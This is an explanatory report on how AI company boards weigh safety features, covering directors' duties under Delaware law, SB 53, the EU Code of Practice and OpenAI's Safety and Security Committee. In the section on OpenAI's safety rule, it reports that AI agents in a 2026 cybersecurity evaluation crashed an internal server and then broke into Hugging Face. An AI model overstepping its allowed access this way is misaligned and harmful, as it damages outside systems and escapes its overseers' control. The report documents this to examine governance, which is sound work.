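# How the boards of AI companies decide on new safety features

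## What a board does and how a safety proposal reaches it

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for a company. It appoints the chief executive, supervises the executives who run the business day to day, and makes a few of the largest decisions itself. At AI companies, some of those decisions concern safety features, which are changes to a product or its release process meant to reduce harm to users or other people. Examples include parental controls on a chatbot and a rule that no new model goes on sale until a separate team has tested it. Safety features cost money, and many also delay a launch or reduce how much people use the product, so people inside a company often disagree about whether to build them.

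Directors settle only a small part of those disagreements. Employees and executives settle the rest, usually without the board hearing of it.

### Who decides what

Shareholders own the company, elect its directors and vote on a few other matters, such as mergers, but they do not choose product features. At a US public company they can put a proposal on the ballot for the annual meeting, though most such votes are advisory. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by the investor advisory firm Glass Lewis, reports that nine of the 29 technology proposals shareholders submitted in the 2025 annual meeting season dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI. Support for such proposals tends to be low. In the 2026 season, environmental and social proposals won an average of 15% of the vote at large US companies in the S&P 500, according to the accounting firm EY's *Seven questions boards should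 ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026). A shareholder who wants parental controls can press for them in public, but cannot force the company to add them without enough votes to replace the directors.

The board delegates the running of the company to management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, and oversees how they use that authority. Directors have legal duties of care and loyalty in this role. *Board Oversight of AI Risk Through an Ethical Lens* (Gregory) extends the role to the development, deployment and use of AI. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) points out that directors serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on information that others present to them. A chief executive may know about a problem long before directors first read about it in the board papers for next quarter's meeting.

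Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors with a written charter that defines their subject. Large companies usually have committees for audit, executive pay and the nomination of directors. EY found technology committees on only 17% of S&P 500 boards in 2026. Most companies had instead widened the remit of an existing committee, usually audit. Meta's board assigned AI to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, according to a Glass Lewis review posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2026. At OpenAI, a safety committee can delay the release of a model. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* describes a typical split in which the full board keeps AI strategy and several committees share the rest. The split matters to anyone proposing a safety feature because audit committee members are more likely to know about accounts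 and internal controls than about teenagers or model testing.

A board can approve a safety feature, oversee it or advise on it, and its power differs greatly between these roles. Suppose a chatbot company plans parental controls. If the board must approve them, management cannot go ahead until the directors vote yes. If the board oversees them, management decides, and directors read reports on how many families have switched the controls on, ask questions, and step in if the answers are bad. If the board only advises, a director who once ran a children's charity might suggest stricter default settings, but the chief executive can ignore the suggestion.

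A company that announces a "board review" of a feature could mean several things. Gregory recommends that boards assign every mission-critical safety risk, meaning one that threatens the core of the business, to a committee, and that the committee's charter, agenda and minutes reflect this. Anyone judging the decision years later can then look up what power the directors had and whether they used it.

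### Three kinds of safety feature

Some safety features protect the company's own users. Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours of use and turn off certain functions. A product team normally builds them. The work takes engineering time, and the controls may lead teenagers to spend less time with the product or leave for a rival that has none.

Other features limit misuse. A filter for dangerous requests checks what a user asks, and often the model's answer before the user sees it, and blocks content such as instructions for making a biological weapon. The user may be the source of the harm, and the victims may be people who have never used the product. The filter will also refuse some legitimate requests, such as those from a vaccine researcher, and the company pays to run it on every message.

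Checks on development or release restrain the company itself. Under a required safety review, the company cannot release a model until a team has tested it and reported the results. Users never see the review, and its main drawback is delay. It also puts management in an awkward position, because the executives who want to launch the model may also decide whether the review is complete. In *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for directors, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) warn boards against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. A release check that management writes, runs and can waive fits that description. For this reason, a release check deserves more of the board's attention than its budget would suggest.

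### From a team to the boardroom

Proposals take different paths at different companies, and AI developers publish little about their process. The steps below are typical of a large technology company, with parental controls as the example.

A safety proposal starts with a product team or a safety team. Someone notices a pattern of harm in complaints from parents or in test results, and writes up the harm, the controls that might reduce it and a rough cost. The team can often build a small change on its own. It can also drop the idea because its engineers have other work, and then nobody above the team hears about it.

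A larger change goes to product leadership, the managers who decide what the company builds next. They weigh parental controls against every other project that needs the same engineers. They may accept the proposal, shrink it to a pilot in one country or put it off until next year. Putting it off several times amounts to refusing it. These managers are often responsible for growth in users or revenue, so a feature that lowers either one starts at a disadvantage, even when everyone agrees that the harm it is meant to prevent is real.

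The proposal next goes to the chief executive and the heads of finance, law and policy. The lawyers ask what legal risks the company would face if it didn't build the feature, and the finance staff ask how much teenagers' use is worth. Executives can approve most features themselves, within a budget the board has already passed, so most successful proposals go no further. They can also refuse a proposal, and the directors may never hear of it unless a company rule requires executives to report refusals.

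When executives want or need a board decision, they take a paper to the relevant committee. Its members question the executives and sometimes the safety team. The committee may then decide the matter itself if its charter allows, send the paper back for better evidence, or recommend a vote by the full board. Several groups have edited the case by the time the full board votes. Their editing can improve it by removing weak numbers and addressing the lawyers' objections. It can also remove an option that management disliked, such as keeping under-18s off the product altogether, and directors who read only the final paper cannot tell that anything is missing.

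A launch can also skip the route entirely. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, yet 47% acknowledged that their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. EY (2026), which ran the survey, concluded that processes and controls were not keeping pace with deployment. Among organisations that put deployments through formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions, which supports the case for requiring a safety review. EY sells assurance services, which is a reason for some caution about the 92% figure, though the admissions about deadlines are harder to dismiss.

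A board committee that hears only from the chief executive depends on what the chief executive chooses to mention. Six companies promised a partial remedy on 29 September 2026, when executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under its terms, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, should run internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an external auditor or evaluator check again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

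Such a committee would hear from auditors directly. But the reports cover controls that already exist, and a team with an idea for a new feature gains no right to present it to the committee. The promise is also voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its message as "police yourselves".

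The proposals that reach directors are usually large, change the company's strategy, carry serious legal risk, or fall under a company rule that reserves them to the board. Boards approve budgets and scrutinise large capital spending, as Sandlin and colleagues explain, but may never hear about the smaller sums spent on experiments and pilots. For a safety feature, though, the cost of building it can be a poor measure of its size. Age estimation, in which software guesses a user's age from signals such as behaviour, might need only a handful of engineers. But if it moved millions of people into a restricted version of the product, the lost use could make it one of the larger commercial decisions of the year.

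A plan to close a chatbot to minors goes to the board because giving up a market changes the company's strategy. A feature also goes to the board when a regulator has demanded it or families are suing over its absence, because the company then faces legal risk. Where a charter or policy requires directors' consent before a release, the proposal goes to them however little it costs.

Directors can also raise safety features themselves, for example by asking why the product has no parental controls. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards request updates on promising AI pilots too small to reach them otherwise, and a board could also request a list of the safety features that management turned down last year. The obstacle is finding time for these requests in board meetings. In a late 2025 survey, about a quarter of directors discussed AI at every board meeting, according to the consulting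 firm Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, and safety features would have taken up only part of those discussions.

### What outsiders can know

Board minutes are private, though a court can order a company to hand them over, and shareholders can sometimes inspect them if they show a proper purpose. Minutes tend to record topics and votes but leave out most of the discussion.

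Lawsuits reveal livelier material, such as emails, chat messages and slides. Each side's lawyers pick the exhibits that help their client, so a damaging email can be genuine but unrepresentative, and the jury may not have seen the reply that softened it. Most of these documents come from employees and executives, so they are better evidence of what management knew than of what directors heard. Boards also take legal advice with future lawsuits in mind. *AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, warns that directors' use of AI tools can expose records to discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents. It advises boards to set rules on which tools directors may use and how long to keep the data.

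Companies have an obvious interest in looking good in their public statements, so these are most useful where a company admits something unflattering or commits itself to something others can check, such as a named committee. A company's silence about a practice is harder to interpret. In a 2024 review of cybersecurity filings, EY cautioned that a company may well follow a practice it does not disclose.

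Surveys of directors reveal some of what boards keep private. In 2025, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US body for board members, asked people who serve public company boards what their boards had done about AI. In NACD's *Governance Surveys*, 27.4% of 146 respondents said their boards had written AI oversight into committee charters, 8.9% had approved an annual budget for AI projects, and 6.2% had set up a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI. Discussion was far more common. More than 62% set aside agenda time for the full board to talk about AI, according to NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*.

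The share of companies that disclose board oversight of AI varies widely with the sample. ISS, another adviser to investors, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that 8% of 3,048 US companies disclosed any such oversight. Glass Lewis found that 54% of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies, did so. An EY review, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, found that four in ten Fortune 100 companies named at least one committee responsible for AI in 2025, up from one in ten a year earlier. Niemann (2025) stresses in *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* that these disclosures are voluntary, so part of the rise may come from companies writing down what their boards already did.

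Nearly all of these companies use AI that somebody else built, and their directors' concerns reflect that. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies, and 71% of them said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Asked which AI risks concerned them most, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44% chose heavy investment without clear returns, and 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs. Directors of a company that makes a chatbot have other things to ask about, including the young teenagers who talk to it late at night, but there are too few such companies to noticeably affect a survey average.

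## What the law requires directors to weigh

Directors' duties come from the law of the state where their company is incorporated. For most large US companies, including Meta, that state is Delaware, where a specialist Court of Chancery hears corporate disputes without a jury and the state Supreme Court hears appeals. Delaware courts look at how directors reached a decision and whether they were watching the company's serious risks, but Delaware law does not prescribe which safety features to build.

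### Decisions that courts leave alone

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they make a business decision. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) traces this standard to a 1985 Delaware case. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

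When directors meet these conditions, the business judgment rule protects them from having a court judge whether their decision was wise. The usual justification is that judges are no better than directors at running companies, and that directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would turn down worthwhile risks.

Suppose a board is considering age estimation for a chatbot, and the finance staff expect it to cost $60 million a year in lost use. The directors read the evidence, question the safety team and approve the feature, and the loss turns out to be $150 million. If shareholders sue the directors, they will almost certainly lose, because the business judgment rule protects the decision. The rule also protects a refusal. If the same directors read the same papers and vote no, and a teenager later comes to harm, shareholders cannot win just by showing that the vote was a mistake. The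 teenager's family can still sue the company, because the rule covers only what directors owe to the company and its shareholders.

Directors can lose this protection if they have a personal stake in the outcome, such as a large holding in an advertising firm that depends on teenage users. If enough of them have such a conflict, they may have to prove to the court that the decision was entirely fair, which is a much harder test. Directors also cannot knowingly let the company break the law because doing so is profitable. If a statute requires age checks, the board can no longer treat whether to have them as a business judgment, though it may still have choices about how to carry them out.

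Directors also take a risk when they vote without preparing properly. Delaware lets them rely in good faith on certain professionals and experts, but Petrin points out that such provisions do not cover AI tools. He reports that in 2026 the Federal Court of Australia saw nothing wrong in itself with directors using AI to get through their board papers. But the court warned against substituting an AI summary for careful reading, and it did not accept the volume of papers as an excuse. The ruling does not bind Delaware judges, but a director who has read only a chatbot's summary of a 90-page safety paper would be unwise to count on the business judgment rule.

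### The oversight duty

Many failures involve no board decision, because the directors never heard about the problem. The oversight duty, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case, covers those failures. Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

In both situations shareholders must show bad faith, which Delaware courts treat as disloyalty. Many company charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not let a charter excuse disloyalty, so disloyal directors may have to pay damages themselves.

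Shareholders usually enforce the duty through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so shareholders generally have to persuade a judge that too many directors could not decide impartially.

The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream, recalled all its products in April 2015 after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. It stopped production, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of money that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders. One of them sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it.

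The case had not reached trial, so Strine took the shareholder's allegations as true. Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants from 2009 onward, including condensation that dripped into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Executives knew about the tests, but the board minutes for 2014 record no discussion of listeria. The only mention of sanitation that year was an executive's remark in September that an outside audit had gone well. Directors first discussed the contamination in late February 2015, two days after the first recall, and then left the response to management.

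According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time for it on the agenda, and management was not required to pass on safety reports. The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that executives regularly briefed them on operations. Strine was not persuaded, because the manuals and inspections showed at best that management was following routine rules, not that the board had any way of learning about food safety. Executives at any company are likely to mention operations at every board meeting, so counting that as oversight would make the duty meaningless.

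The standard is still low. Directors have wide discretion over the design of the system, and the court asks only whether they made a good-faith effort to have one. Strine cites a case against General Motors that the Court of Chancery dismissed, even though customers had died, because GM had a system for reporting risk to its board. The shareholders' argument that the system should have been better was not enough.

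Strine also had to decide whether one of Blue Bell's directors, W.J. Rankin, could be impartial about suing the chief executive. Rankin owed his 28-year career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after Rankin. The lower court considered him independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive over who should chair the board. Strine disagreed, because suing someone is a far bigger step than voting against them. The same reasoning could apply at an AI company whose founder has filled the board with old friends.

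Two years later, in September 2021, the Court of Chancery ruled on a similar claim against Boeing's directors. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to pursue most of their suit because they had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). The shareholders alleged that the board had set up no system of its own for reporting on airplane safety and had not responded adequately to red flags, including press reports about the crashes. They also accused the board of a misplaced focus on rapid production, according to a case note on JD Supra. Boeing's board agreed to settle for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

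Under these cases, the oversight duty makes it risky for directors to have no regular reports on how the product affects teenagers, or to receive alarming reports and do nothing. It does not oblige them to approve parental controls. If they discuss the reports seriously, a decision to build something cheaper, or to wait, is again mostly a business judgment.

### How far the duty reaches AI products

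Strine called food safety "mission critical" at Blue Bell, and Delaware judges have since expected boards to oversee such risks more rigorously. The judges have given no clear test for which risks qualify, according to Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. The clearest examples involve laws that a company must obey to stay in business, as food and aircraft manufacturers must. Like Blue Bell, a company that sells a single chatbot depends on one product that the public has to trust. But far fewer laws set safety standards for chatbots than for ice cream, and suing directors over a business risk is much harder than suing them over a breach of the law.

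A 2022 ruling about the software company SolarWinds shows how hard it is to hold directors liable for failing to oversee a risk. Shareholders sued after hackers used the company's products to get into its customers' systems. The judge accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers, but he dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke a law. He thought a claim without such a violation might succeed only in an extreme hypothetical case. According to the Harvard post, AI could present such a case because some of its risks are so severe. That may be right for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but it is harder to argue for a chatbot that causes teenagers to lose sleep.

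The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that the oversight duty also applies to executives. A head of product who sees a pattern of serious harm and keeps it from the board could therefore face a claim.

In May 2026, Petrin found that courts had given little specific guidance on directors' AI-related duties. The suits Petrin reviews over harmful AI products are against companies. In one, a federal court in Florida let claims proceed against Character Technologies and Google over a chatbot that had allegedly caused a child's suicide. The court reasoned that releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk of harm, and therefore a duty to take precautions. The case later settled.

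Petrin argues that rulings of this kind will also help to define directors' duties. A company that loses such a case pays damages, and its shareholders can then ask why the board did nothing about a risk that a court had already called foreseeable.

### Meta's privacy case

A trial against Meta's directors might have shown what the oversight duty demands of a technology company. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2012, Facebook, as Meta was then called, had already promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, not to collect users' personal data without their consent. In 2019 it paid the FTC about $5 billion for breaking that promise.

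Shareholders claimed that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and executives had ignored warning signs and repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that they also accused the board of improperly agreeing to the $5 billion payment to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to repay the company's losses themselves. Bloomberg Law puts the original demand at $7 billion or more, while DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025) gives $8 billion. The shareholders were in a stronger position than the SolarWinds investors because they could point to a legal obligation that the company had broken, its promise to the FTC.

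The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was the first on an oversight claim under *Caremark*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The court had set aside eight days, but the parties settled after one day of testimony, a few days before Zuckerberg was due to take the stand. In April 2026 the court approved the $190 million settlement, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought, with insurers paying at least some of it.

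Because a settlement creates no precedent, the case gives a board weighing a safety feature better evidence of what a dispute can cost than of what the law requires. The judge never ruled on whether the directors had acted in bad faith, or on how many warnings a board can leave unanswered before its inaction becomes disloyal. DLA Piper concludes that the limits of directors' liability remain unsettled, and suggests that the prospect of testifying made a settlement more attractive.

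Companies can also reincorporate in another state. DLA Piper notes that some, such as Dropbox and Tripadvisor, have left Delaware. It also notes that Nevada has written the business judgment rule into statute, which some companies consider more predictable. Directors of an AI company incorporated elsewhere cannot assume that the Delaware cases will govern them.

### Harm to people outside the company

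In all of these suits, the shareholders complained that their company had lost money. But many safety features mainly protect people other than shareholders, and a company can seriously harm those people without losing money.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who runs a website on corporate governance, argued that directors' duties to shareholders require them to consider how their decisions affect the whole economy. Most of Meta's public shareholders are large funds that own shares in many companies, so their returns depend mostly on the economy as a whole. If Meta earns more by damaging public health or political life, these funds may lose more on their other investments than they gain on their Meta shares. McRitchie said Meta's directors had an incentive to disregard those effects because they held so much of their own wealth in Meta shares.

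Laster dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct and do not have to protect those shareholders' other investments. He considered the point so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it, and added that a lower court could not change it.

Laster said McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", which are a business's effects on others that its own costs do not reflect. A factory that switches to a cheaper and dirtier process keeps all the extra profit, while the pollution spreads across the neighbourhood. The usual remedies Laster lists, such as a ban, a tax on the pollution or a subsidy for cleaner competitors, all come from government. A company can also rewrite its directors' duties in its charter. At Meta that would require Zuckerberg's consent, because his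 special shares gave him a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the stock.

A safety filter might cost a chatbot company $30 million a year and make it harder for users to plan an attack. Under ordinary Delaware law, the directors owe no fiduciary duty to the likely victims. Their duties require them to consider an attack only so far as it would hurt the company, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. If an attack would do $2 billion of damage and the company would bear $200 million of it, the directors have no duty to shareholders to consider the other $1.8 billion.

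Directors may still vote for the filter. Laster accepted that directors pursuing long-term value for shareholders can consider how a decision affects "stakeholders, the economy, and society", according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary of the opinion. Meta's lawyers argued that directors may consider such groups but are not required to.

A director who supports a costly feature should therefore explain how it helps the company in the long run. Parents may be more willing to let their children use a product with good controls, and a regulator may treat a company more gently if it acted before it had to. The director does not have to prove these benefits, because the business judgment rule protects an honest and informed belief even if it turns out to be wrong. A director who argues only that the victims matter more than the shareholders' money may be right ethically but has a weaker legal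 case. This gives directors a reason to put moral concerns in commercial language, so board minutes are an unreliable guide to why they voted as they did.

### Companies with a public purpose

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have wider duties. In Delaware they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. The directors of such a company would have to consider the interests of the possible victims of an attack when they voted on the filter.

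Directors would not have to put those victims first. Delaware's statute does not say how much weight each interest deserves, and it protects an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders with a minimum stake, generally 2% of the shares, can sue to enforce the balancing, so the victims cannot. The legal form helps directors defend a safety feature they already want, but it does little to make reluctant directors approve one.

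OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety and security. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, has been tracking them. On safety and security matters, directors of the new corporation must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee that can delay OpenAI's releases belongs to the nonprofit's board and must also put the mission first.

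Under this rule, an OpenAI director could not use a $30 million reduction in profits as a reason to reject the filter. The director could presumably still argue that spending the money on some other protection would do more for the mission.

Whether directors can consider revenue depends on whether a decision counts as a safety and security matter, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. A stricter check before a model's release clearly seems to qualify. Parental controls might qualify too, or the company might treat them as an ordinary product decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language.

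The rule also has little effect on decisions that never reach a director. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general secured their concessions for exactly this kind of decision, but it could not establish whether the nonprofit's safety committee had heard about the earlier failures.

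### What SB 53 and the EU Code add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main obligations on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The law does not require a board safety committee or a minimum safety budget.

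The law involves directors through its whistleblower rule, which requires a large developer to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report such dangers or violations of the law. At least once a quarter, the developer must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Directors who receive such a report will find it hard to claim later that they weren't warned.

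SB 53 may also strengthen oversight suits, because a developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Shareholders could then point to the kind of legal breach that was missing in the SolarWinds case, but they would still have to show bad faith.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the board's role in more detail. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company, and to assign oversight to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. A risk or audit committee of the board is one accepted arrangement. The Code's template also requires an executive who monitors these risks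 and does not run research or product development. Those in charge must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both SB 53 and the Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's existing policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the newer document the company only "may" seek outside input. The newer document also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally, which the older policy covers. OpenAI kept the older policy in effect, but only the newer one exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, so the law gives companies a reason to promise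 less in the documents it enforces.

Both texts deal with very large-scale harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Boards have to take these texts into account when deciding on a release check, but the texts contain little that applies to parental controls. For those, boards have to look to child-safety laws and directors' general duties.

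## Which body decides, and whether it can say no

Delaware law leaves companies largely free to choose who decides on safety, and the EU's Code accepts several arrangements. AI companies and similar technology companies have tried four kinds of body: the full board, a committee of the board, a trust that appoints directors, and an ethics board outside the company. All four can discuss a safety feature, but they differ in what they can do when management disagrees.

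| Body | Powers | Independence from management | Expertise | How management can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | Can approve or stop anything, and can replace the chief executive | The chief executive usually has a seat | Broad, seldom technical | Treat the feature as an ordinary product decision, so that it never comes to a vote |
| Board committee | Whatever its charter allows | Can exclude executives | Can include specialists | Argue that the decision falls outside the charter, or tell members too little |
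| Trust that appoints directors | Elects and removes directors, with no vote on products | Trustees need have no shares or job at the company | Depends on the trustees and on the directors they pick | Act before the trust can change the board, or have shareholders override it |
| Outside ethics board | Usually only advises, though a contract can make some decisions binding | Members work elsewhere, but the company usually pays | Can include specialists the company lacks | Ignore the advice, stop asking for it or close the board |

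### The full board

The full board has the most formal power. It can refuse a launch, order management to build a feature, rewrite a committee's charter and dismiss the chief executive, but it has the least time to consider any one product.

OpenAI's directors learned the practical limits of that power in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors. Directors who refuse a release or insist on an expensive safety feature face a milder version of the same risk, so it helps if they have explained their reasons to employees before the dispute begins.

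### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A committee can give safety more time than the full board can, and it can exclude the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) originally included him. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training a new frontier model. Four directors sat on it: Bret Taylor, who was the chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five members were senior employees from research, safety and security, so six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were supposed to judge. Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, joined in June.

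This first version of the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), OpenAI said that, as a result of the review, the SSC would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on the committee, while Altman and the employees left it.

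The SSC's powers grew as well. Executives would brief it on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. But it held this authority "along with the full board", and OpenAI did not say whose decision would stand if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

The third version of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) came out of the company's restructuring in October 2025. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreements with California and Delaware describe the SSC as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements give the SSC a contractual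 right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The larger gain may be that those powers are now harder to remove. OpenAI's board created them in 2024 and could presumably have withdrawn them, but the company has now promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep them. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot check which actions need approval or what happens if the company goes ahead without it.

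### What the committee has stopped

In his November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he had to answer under oath as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the trial transcript of 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

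Sworn testimony from the committee's chair is much better evidence than a company's description of what a committee may do, and it shows that a board-level body at a leading AI company has held up products. It does not show how much management resisted. The public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result. Management may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee's authority, or because the delays were short, since waiting a week for a test to finish hurts the business much less than adding a filter that drives away customers.

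The committee's requests for data may matter as much as the two formal delays. A committee that reviews every major release can slow one down by asking a question that nobody has answered. If a member asks how a new model responds to a teenager in distress, and the company has not tested this, the safety team has a reason to run the test and management has a reason to want it finished. A member has to think of the question first, which is an argument for having specialists on the committee.

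The SSC seems to interpret its subject broadly. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers "the impact to people's mental health" as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that it can ask for a delay until the company has put certain safeguards in place. If so, the committee could make parental controls a condition of releasing a new chatbot. It would have less leverage over a chatbot already on sale, or over models still in testing, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because there would be no launch to delay.

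### Overlapping boards and part-time members

The main criticism of the SSC is that, when OpenAI restructured, three of its four members sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Kolter, the fourth, was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on both. If the other three voted to block a release, they would be overruling a company they also directed. The nonprofit's strongest sanction is to replace the company's directors, but most of its own directors would then have to vote on removing themselves from the company's board.

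The 2025 agreements required OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but each joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

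OpenAI filled the nonprofit-only seat on 9 September 2026 with Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published in October 2026, accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board too.

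The same page lists directors' financial ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo, who has been on the SSC since it was formed, owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, runs Sierra, which partners with OpenAI. A director who owns part of a supplier could lose money if safety checks slowed OpenAI's growth, and Delaware courts take such interests seriously when they judge independence. Neither tie proves that a director has voted differently because of it.

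Critics also doubt that part-time directors can keep up with a company that releases models so often, particularly since the committee has no publicly known staff of its own. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he now stays out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

OpenAI has said little in reply. The OpenAI Foundation came closest to an answer when it announced Christiano's appointment, calling him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and arguing that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves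 out the nonprofit's most important power, though he may not have been thinking of the SSC because the question was about research.

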